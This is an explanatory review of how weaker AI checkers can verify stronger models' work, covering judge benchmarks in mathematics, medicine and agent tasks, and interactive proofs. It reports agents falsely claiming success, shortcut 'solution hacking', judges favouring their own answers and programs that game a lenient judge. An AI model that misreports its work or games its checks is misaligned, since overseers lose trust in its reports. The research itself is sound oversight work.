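Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a result is correct by *a* / (1 − *d*). In the example, those odds start at 4 to 1. A detection rate of 0.68 multiplies them by about 3, and a rate of 0.17 by about 1.14. Accepting more correct work can't make up for poor detection. Even if the checker accepts every correct result, it multiplies the odds by only 1 / (1 − *d*), which is 1.2 when *d* is 0.17. For 99% of accepted results to be correct, the checker in this example would need to catch about 96% of errors.

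A stronger worker may still be the better choice, because it is right more often before any checking. Suppose a weak worker is right half the time and the checker catches 68% of its errors, while a strong worker is right 90% of the time and the checker catches 17%. If the checker accepts 95% of correct results from either worker, about 75% of the weak worker's accepted results are correct, compared with 91% of the strong worker's. Checking therefore adds about 25 percentage points to the weak worker's accuracy but only about one to the strong worker's.

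Checking sometimes nearly closes the gap between weaker and stronger workers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The larger model's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. With strong workers, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, whether the checker was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

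The same ratio determines when a checker should overrule a majority vote. Suppose an answer with three votes out of four is right 80% of the time, and an answer with one vote is right 10% of the time. The odds of being right are then 4 to 1 for the majority answer and 1 to 9 for the minority answer. To justify switching, the checker would have to be 36 times as likely to approve the minority answer when it is right as when it is wrong, so a checker whose ratio is 3 should not overrule the vote.

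*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this criterion to predict which checkers would help small open models choose among four attempts at a problem. A stronger checker raised accuracy over the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. When each small model checked its own attempts, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. The candidate answers, the instructions and the rule for acting on the verdict were the same in both conditions, which is good evidence that the choice of checker made the difference. However, the paper tested only stronger and equal checkers, not weaker ones.

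### Catching mistakes in olympiad proofs

Zhou and colleagues could grade answers automatically because their problems had known final answers, but much of what workers return has no known answer to check against. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore paid mathematicians to grade every step of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. The solutions were written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models at the time. The mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong.

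The graders counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if its own reasoning was sound, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was. Based on Pandit and colleagues' percentages, 42 of the solutions were correct by that standard and 158 were not. The table below shows how some of the 29 checkers did on whole solutions. The last column comes from a separate test in which the checker had to name the first wrong step.

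| Checker | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | First wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 83% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 77% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 58% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 20% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 16% | 1% |

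The weakest checkers approved almost everything. But some small models did much better than the 17% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. For example, gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the wrong solutions. This is evidence that a much smaller model can detect a bad proof from a frontier model.

The measure is also generous, because a wrong solution contained about five wrong steps on average, and flagging any step was enough to reject it, even if that step was correct. When gpt-oss-20B had to name the first wrong step, it succeeded 40% of the time. The higher figure applies if an orchestrator only needs to discard bad work, but 40% is the relevant figure if it has to tell the worker what to fix.

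Pandit and colleagues also compared how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 caught errors in each other's solutions. All three caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model, which had written only four fully correct solutions out of 72. Claude Sonnet 4 largely failed to find errors in the other two models' work. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result, this time on harder material and with human labels, although two researchers worked on both papers. A stronger model's errors weren't always harder to catch, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions.

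In a typical miss, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one value. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved the step without mentioning the gap.

### Why checking one's own work is a different test

*Hard2Verify* also reports that when the three models graded their own solutions, they usually graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. Pandit and colleagues infer that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

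This does not overturn the finding about stronger workers, partly because a model grading its own work is checking a solution no more advanced than it can write. It can still miss an error for the same reason it made it. A checker weaker than the worker may face methods it would not have found and errors it would not have recognised. Claude Sonnet 4 managed to grade its own work but did badly when checking a stronger model's.

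A checker can also beat the worker's score in this comparison while missing most errors. If it approves every step, it is right whenever the worker is, so their scores are equal. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Across the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of correct steps and rejected 43.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, if half the steps were correct, it would grade about 71% of steps correctly, compared with the worker's score of 50%, while missing more than half of the errors.

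How well a model catches its own errors doesn't set an upper limit on how well another model could catch them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), every checker judged the same wrong answers from six models to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each answer. The checkers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. A checker from a different family may therefore help, but only if that benefit outweighs any shortfall in ability.

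### Tests with models from 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, and later checkers have improved. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each *Hard2Verify* solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. But the solutions date from 2025, and GPT-5.4 mini may no longer be weaker than the models that wrote them. Rising scores on a fixed set of solutions show that checkers are catching up with older models, but not whether weak checkers are keeping up with current ones.

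Barkallah and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. Even after eight runs, the model missed roughly 40% of the errors. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may have been real errors.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) provides the best test of whether newer models still approve too much flawed work. Experts graded 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral-level problems. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38% and accepted 96%. When the checker also had to give a sound reason for its verdict, the rejection rate fell to 55% for GPT-5.5 and 35% for Claude Opus 4.8.

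These rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary work, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model had given inconsistent verdicts, which removed the obvious cases. The proofs also came from a mixture of strong models, so the results are better evidence about the effect of the checker's ability than about the gap between a particular worker and checker.

Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 model configurations proved results and how well they checked proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Better provers rejected more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49). GPT-5.5, for example, often treated harmless omissions as serious errors. Because the gain in detection came with more false alarms, proving ability correlated only weakly with the overall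 checking score (0.21).

Claude Opus 4.8 did not fit the pattern. It was one of the best provers but rejected only 47% of the invalid proofs in this subset, while GLM-5.2, a considerably weaker prover, rejected 58%. A model can therefore accept invalid proofs because it applies a lenient standard or because it lacks ability, and these causes call for different fixes.

Naik and colleagues make the strongest case that small checkers have unused ability. They compared four small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on human-graded olympiad proofs. The small models came within about 10 points of the large ones in balanced accuracy. Most of the difference came from flawed proofs, which the small models accepted 13 points more often on average. The two groups differed by only about one point in how often they rejected correct proofs.

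Results depended heavily on the prompt. With a strict step-by-step prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points. Naik and colleagues got better results by combining the verdicts from a set of specialised prompts, which raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset, level with or above the larger models using ordinary prompts.

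That result fits the primes example, where Qwen2.5-72B could solve the problem but didn't when it mattered. It suggests that some of the shortfall comes from how developers ask a small model to check. It does not show that prompts can make up for a lack of ability on problems far too hard for the checker, because none of these 2026 proof studies pairs every worker with every checker, as Zhou and colleagues did.

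### Agent runs and checks written as programs

Orchestrators often have to judge whether a worker completed a series of actions, such as changing a booking, and workers sometimes report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell these false successes from real ones on τ²-Bench. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions tried. Giving Claude Sonnet the full task specification, which was more than the worker had seen, changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632.

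In this case the judges had the information they needed but could not use it well. On another benchmark, AppWorld, they gave lower failure scores to runs that reported success than to runs that reported failure, regardless of the actual outcome. A purpose-built detector did far better on the same data. Judges miss further kinds of error in specialist work, but these results show that a confident report can mislead them on routine tasks too.

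Most judges that read proofs err by accepting invalid work, but checkers can also err by rejecting valid work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid results but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

For an orchestrator, rejecting correct work can be better than accepting errors. If a checker accepts half of the correct results and rejects 95% of the wrong ones, a correct result is 10 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. With a worker that is right 80% of the time, about 98% of accepted results are then correct. However, the orchestrator discards half of the worker's correct results, so it has to run more attempts or leave some tasks unfinished.

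## What do model judges miss in specialist work?

A checker can be as capable as the worker in general and still lack the specialist knowledge a result depends on. Suppose a clinical agent should order 40 milliequivalents of potassium chloride for a patient with low potassium, but orders 40 milligrams. The patient and the drug are right, the order is in the correct format, and the agent reports that the task is complete. A pharmacist would see the problem immediately. One milliequivalent of potassium chloride weighs about 75 milligrams, so the patient would get about a seventy-fifth of the intended dose.

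In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested whether model judges could catch errors in the work of clinical agents, which looked up test results and placed orders in a simulated health-record system. Ghafouri took 193 runs that had passed two automatic checks and made 416 faulty copies. Each copy contained one of eight kinds of error, such as swapped units, the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then judged the copies and the originals.

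The two middle columns below show, in percentage points, how much more often the judges flagged a faulty copy than its original. A judge that flagged everything would score zero.

| What the judge could read | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
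| Also the data the record system returned | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Most of the failure came from missing evidence. Open models that were guessing when they saw only the final answer did well once they had the patient's data. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 18 points. An orchestrator that reads only a worker's summary is in a similar position to the judges in the first row, which saw only the final answer.

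These errors were also fairly easy to check for, because each broke a rule that could be written into a program. Ghafouri's rule-based checker and the judges together caught 97% of them. Much specialist work goes wrong in ways that nobody has written a rule for.

### Missing advice

A medical answer can be accurate but omit an important warning, and a model judge can miss the omission. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer about exercise in pregnancy that a clinician marked incomplete because it did not advise against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model judge also marked it incomplete, but because it did not mention conditions such as preeclampsia. If an orchestrator had sent the answer back with the judge's objection, the subagent could have added those conditions and still left out the warning about weights.

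When the judge and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

DeLucia and colleagues tested three judge models on 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, for which clinicians had recorded what was missing and how much harm it could do. They measured how often a judge rated a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.56. On a larger set of general health conversations, the best score was 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

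The results on the larger set are harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 produced the reference labels by applying clinicians' criteria. The judges were also only moderately capable models, the strongest being GPT-5 Mini.

Medical training did not fix the problem in either study. OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training, did no better than the general Llama 3.3 70B. In Ghafouri's experiment, MedGemma did worse than the general Gemma model of the same size, and it was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Both medical models are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about what a specialised frontier model could do.

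Stronger judges also disagree with specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and three frontier models compared AI tools' answers to questions from clinical practice. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but not about the rest of the ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the specialists' ranking and −1 means the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.20, partly because it favoured its own answers.

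### Right answers without the reasoning

In science, a model can give the correct final answer with an argument that doesn't establish it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. In one of their cases, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that the figure matched, but it never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so its solution didn't rule them out.

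The auditors asked three questions about each solution:

- Did a shortcut replace a step that the problem was meant to test?
- Did it avoid the skill in question, as opposed to using it in an unexpected way?
- Did the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fitted some of the conditions?

Trying out candidates is not a fault in itself. One chemistry solution that passed first derived an equation from the data, then used it to exclude the rival compounds.

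Experts with PhDs in the relevant fields labelled 300 solutions to hard problems, written by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same three models then judged the solutions by majority vote, but no model voted on its own. The last column below is calculated from the experts' labels.

| Subject | Solutions the experts flagged | Share of those the judges caught | Judges' agreement with experts | Agreement if every solution were approved |
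|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.9% | 76% | 79.6% | 54.1% |
| Physics | 26.5% | 58% | 81.6% | 73.5% |
| Chemistry | 33.0% | 44% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

Overall, the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. In chemistry, they agreed with the experts no more often than a checker that approved everything would have. Only one expert labelled each solution, so experts might disagree about some of these misses.

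The share of solutions flagged also depended heavily on the judge. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, Claude flagged 25.8%, Gemini 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. An orchestrator using GPT-5.2 would have sent back nearly twice as much of the same work as one using Claude or Gemini. Tightening the instructions made this worse, and GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of solutions under the strictest rules.

Ren and colleagues read the cases where judges and experts disagreed. They concluded that the judges assessed whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the worker had carried out the decisive steps. In chemistry, that might mean calculating the composition of every rival compound. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the remaining misses in chemistry and physics to the judges' inability to redo such work, which they argue no instruction can make up for.

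That is probably part of the explanation, but some judges also seem able to do the work and don't do it when they are grading. One solution claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, when it equals 23² × 1867. The expert did the arithmetic, but the judge accepted the claim, though a frontier model can surely do that division. Replacing Claude Opus 4.7 on the panel with Qwen3.7-Max also lowered agreement with the experts, even though Qwen3.7-Max had solved slightly more of the problems (45.6% against 42.0%).

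Shortcuts matter more to an orchestrator that needs a sound argument, such as a proof, than to one that needs only a correct answer. Ren and colleagues also count it as a hack when a model finds six consecutive primes with a given product by searching near the right size, but an orchestrator can confirm that answer by multiplying. Their published rates imply that Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions were right about 43% of the time and its unflagged ones about 42%. For the much weaker GPT-4.1, the figures were 7% and 14%. On these problems, shortcuts were therefore linked to wrong answers from the weaker model but were barely related to whether the stronger model's answers were right.

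### Making the judge solve the task first

If judges fail because they don't redo the work, one remedy is to make them do it. In commit-first judging, the judge answers the question before it receives the worker's answer, and the system accepts the worker's answer only if the two match. This is stricter than telling a judge to solve the problem first, because here the judge cannot revise its answer after reading the worker's.

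*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the idea on four small Python tasks. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 12 rounds of eight programs. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. The ranges 1–2 and 2–3 should become 1–3, while 1–2 and 3–4 should stay separate. The search settled on a program that merged both pairs. With Claude Opus 4.8 as an ordinary judge, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The judge correctly described what the faulty line did but cited it as a reason for full marks. With the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 4 of 96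 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

Gozel then had each judge attempt the task three times. Haiku solved it all three times, and Opus solved it once. The judge's own misunderstanding of "touching" apparently made the faulty program look right to it.

With commit-first judging by Opus, no faulty programs got through on this task in either run. That may have been luck, because if Opus really solves the task only a third of the time, it could easily have committed to a wrong answer.

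That did happen on another task, parsing written durations. Neither judge solved it in three attempts. Commit-first judging raised the number of wrong programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the final programs passed exactly the same share of the hidden tests as the judge's own faulty answer, but their scores stayed near perfect.

This experiment was very small, with only four tasks, two of which the worker solved too easily to reveal anything. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Three successes against one is weak evidence of a difference between the two judges. If two equally good models succeeded in four of six attempts between them, the smaller one would succeed in all three of its own attempts one time in five. The result is more convincing because the judges differed much more in how many faulty programs they let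 through, though the smaller judge had only one run.

It is still plausible that a judge's reliability depends on the task, and that a developer therefore can't infer it from the model's price or general ranking. Reliability is also cheap to check. Gozel had each judge solve all four tasks three times, which cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus.

A judge with a reliable reference answer does not have to depend on its own solution. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) used 1,200 model answers that people had labeled as correct or incorrect, and found that judges struggled on questions they could not answer themselves. They did considerably better when given correct answers written by people. With these references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human labels more often than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. An orchestrator rarely has such an answer for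 new work, because it would then have no reason to delegate the task. But a developer could write reference answers for a sample of past tasks and use them to decide which kinds of work the judge may approve.

### Judging research proposals

Some specialist judgments have no reference answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

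Other researchers' scores implied the same preference in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it in 60%, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Each model's margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between models and researchers is probably real. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so doing well on those tests does not seem to be enough to do well on this one.

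Part of the problem was a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of expertise. Each proposal responded to a written research question, and the instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well it answered that question. Baig and colleagues found that the models' explanations still relied on this in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. This is speculative, but an orchestrator may be prone to the same bias, because it writes the assignments and may overrate work that follows them closely.

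The human judgments used as the standard are also shaky. Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and before the discussions and filtering their preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research.

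### Where judges match experts

Substantial evidence also favors model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared judges' verdicts with experts' and finds agreement between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, as the chemistry results above show, and it depends on what counts as agreement. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

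*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) provides a stronger result because it compares model judges with other experts. A jury of models and a second panel of people both rescored cases that expert panels had already scored. The jury's scores correlated better with the original panels' than the second panel's did, for diagnosis (0.68 against 0.40), reasoning (0.66 against 0.31) and safety (0.52 against 0.29). The second panel scored only 30 cases, against 300 for the jury, so the exact gap is uncertain. But experts often disagree with one another, so a model judge that doesn't fully agree with a panel may still be as good as another expert.

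A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of judgment it makes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites high agreement between judges and people on summaries of clinical notes, a fairly constrained task. In another study it cites, the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. A judge that reliably assesses factual completeness may therefore be unreliable on whether a treatment is appropriate, even for the same document.

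In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show how much results can vary with the material. They gave three inexpensive language models the same written criteria for 5,003 judgments that people had already made. On essays by language learners, the models chose the same level as the human label 14% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. On long answers to everyday questions, the models scored 65% to 72% and the raters 55%. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer scored 68%, so the models' higher scores don't necessarily mean they judged the answers better than people did.

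They also tested two decision models, cheaper classifiers that return probabilities instead of written explanations. These often did about as well as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. But on criteria with graded levels, all the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. The human raters may have followed unwritten conventions that were not available to any model, so some disagreements with their labels may not be model mistakes. Still, agreement between two judges is much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appears.

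Experts can help by writing down what to look for. When DeLucia and colleagues gave judges a clinician's checklist for each health conversation, the judges' scores rose from at most 0.66 to between 0.85 and 0.93. The researchers discount this result because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to produce the reference labels, but it suggests that different models apply a specialist's list in much the same way. When the judges wrote their own checklists for the prenatal and mental health questions, they scored 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing.

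## What can an interactive proof guarantee to a weak checker?

A judge's error detection rate depends on whose work it is checking, so the rate for a new worker is unknown until it is measured. For some tasks, a weak checker can remove this uncertainty with an interactive proof, a procedure for questioning a powerful worker it does not trust. The procedure limits how often the checker accepts wrong answers, whatever the worker does.

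Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. They called the worker the prover and the checker the verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier's running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the claim, but it can choose its questions at random. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two conditions in their modern form, with small error rates ε₁ and ε₂:

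- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover gets it accepted with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε₂, whichever prover it faces.

Soundness matters most to an orchestrator, because "whichever prover" includes one that training has shaped to get past the check.

Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, works through one of the original examples. When a square number that isn't a multiple of 7 is divided by 7, the remainder is always 1, 2 or 4. Suppose a prover claims that no square leaves a remainder of 3. The verifier secretly picks a random number *r* that isn't a multiple of 7 and flips a coin. It sends the prover the remainder of *r*² on heads or 3*r*² on tails, and the prover must say how the coin landed. With *r* = 2, those remainders are 4 and 5. Because the claim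 is true, only heads can produce 1, 2 or 4, so the prover can answer correctly every time. If the prover instead makes the claim about 2, it is false, because 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The verifier now uses 2*r*² for tails, and heads and tails each produce 1, 2 and 4 equally often. The prover can only guess, and has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten tosses right.

If the modulus is 7, the verifier could list the squares. If it is hundreds of digits long and the verifier doesn't know its factors, the verifier has no known fast way to settle the question alone. It can still run this test, because it flipped the coins and so knows the right answers to its own questions.

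### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check in 1977 that is closer to ordinary delegated work. A worker multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, and returns a table *C*. The checker has to test whether *C* is correct without repeating the multiplication.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the worker returns 51 in the last position. The checker picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *C* times *t*. For *t* = (1, 1), *Bt* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Bt*) is (41, 93), but *Ct* is (41, 94), so the checker rejects. There are four possible lists:

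| *t* | *A*(*Bt*) | *Ct* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The chance of missing an error is at most one half, for tables of any size. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give a short proof in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* between the true product and *C* has a non-zero entry in some row *j* and column *k*. With the other elements of *t* fixed, switching the *k*th element from 0 to 1 changes row *j* of *Dt* by that entry, so row *j* can be zero for at most one of the two settings. At least half of all lists therefore expose the error.

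Freivalds' check saves more work as the tables grow. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes three products of a table and a list, or at most 3 million multiplications. Ten rounds with fresh lists take at most 30 million, about 3% of the full job, and miss an error with probability at most 1 in 1,024, or just under 0.1%. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap, but for large enough tables even the best known method takes more steps than the check. Wang describes a variant that builds the list from the powers of one random number, which lowers the miss rate to 0.1% in a single round for tables of this size.

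Ten rounds of Freivalds' check always accept a correct matrix product and accept a wrong one with probability at most 1 in 1,024, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that the result is right by at least 1,024. For the judge in the earlier example, which caught 17% of errors, an acceptance multiplied the odds by only about 1.14.

The guarantee comes from the checker's coin tosses, so it holds for accidental and deliberate errors alike. It requires the worker to hand over *C* before it can learn *t*, because a worker that knew *t* would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of *C* and still pass that check.

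### From one calculation to a whole class of problems

Testing algebra at random points works for much more than matrix products. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lance Fortnow and three colleagues published in 1990. It lets a verifier confirm the total of an enormous number of terms without adding them up.

Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, *g* takes the values 1, 1, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 11. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count.

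1. The prover adds up over *y* alone and sends the formula *s*(*x*) = 2 + 7*x*. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates *s*(5) = 37. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *y*) = 11 + 15*y*. The verifier checks that 11 + 26 = 37, picks another random number, say 4, and gets 71.
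4. The verifier calculates *g*(5, 4) itself, also gets 71, and accepts.

A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2 + 8*x*. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would match the true one for at most one of the verifier's 101 possible choices. With any other choice, the prover has to defend a new false claim in the next round, and the verifier checks the final claim by calculating *g* directly. The verifier accepts the false total with probability at most 2 in 101, and a larger modulus can make that probability as small as needed. With 50 variables, the sum would have more than a quadrillion terms, but the protocol would need only 50 rounds.

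This lets a weak checker verify claims that have no known short certificate. For example, there is no known short proof that a social network has no group of 300 mutual friends. But we can write a formula that equals 1 when its variables pick out such a group and 0 otherwise. Summing the formula over all possible choices counts the groups, so "there is no such group" becomes the claim that a very long sum equals 0. The modulus must be large enough that a nonzero count can't wrap round to 0. A strong enough prover can then convince the checker through sum-check.

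Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input (the class PSPACE). A fast verifier that asks random questions can therefore check answers to problems that would take it longer than the age of the universe to solve.

Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, and Wang points out that for general computations, even an honest prover using sum-check needs more than polynomial time. No real worker could do that much computation. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a protocol that a real worker could run. It treats the task as a circuit, a diagram of simple logical operations, and applies sum-check to one layer at a time, from the output back to the input.

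If the circuit has *S* operations and its longest chain of dependent operations has length *D*, the honest prover's time is polynomial in *S*. For an input of length *n*, the verifier's time is roughly proportional to *n* + *D*, apart from logarithmic factors. Complexity theorists call such protocols doubly efficient. The verifier saves a lot of time when the work splits into many parallel parts, because *D* is then small, but little when each step depends on the last.

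### Tasks that include human judgment

All of this requires a task that someone can write out as a precise computation. Reviewing a contract doesn't qualify, because it depends partly on a lawyer's opinion, which nobody can write out that way. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) handle such tasks by writing them as ordinary programs that sometimes consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions, such as a human expert or a database. The verifier can consult the oracle too, but should do so far less often than the program does.

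Earlier researchers handled such tasks by adding a second prover to argue against the first, which is the debate in the title. Chen and colleagues use only one prover, though other researchers had already proved that this can't work for every program. For example, suppose a program asks an expert 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One wrong answer reverses the result, so the verifier would have to check every answer.

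Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the program is robust. A program is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a company wants to know whether most of 10,000 customer complaints concern billing, and the split is never so close that changing 1% of the answers would matter. Then ε is 0.01. In the simplest of their protocols:

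1. The worker runs the whole program and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
2. The worker proves, with a cryptographic protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that it has a record matching the fingerprint and that the program gives the claimed output on that record.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, here 200, has the worker reveal them, and puts the same questions to the human expert. It rejects if any answer differs.

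If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain none of the errors with probability at most (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, robustness means the output is still right. Reducing the 13% to 0.1% would require the expert to answer 688 questions. The result is attractive because that number would be the same for a million complaints.

The paper proves four such theorems. In the table, σ means that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ. A program has *d* levels if its questions can depend on earlier answers up to *d* levels deep.

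| Assumption about the task | Cheating prover's computing power | Oracle questions the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed by the input | unlimited | about σ/ε |
| Robust, with *d* levels of questions | unlimited | about σ*d*/ε |
| Robust, with any number of levels | polynomial time | 2/ε, for an error of at most ½ |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | polynomial time | 1 |

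The last row needs no robustness, but the verifier has to query the polynomial at a random point. A human expert can't answer such a query. For a database, the answer generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy would have to compute it.

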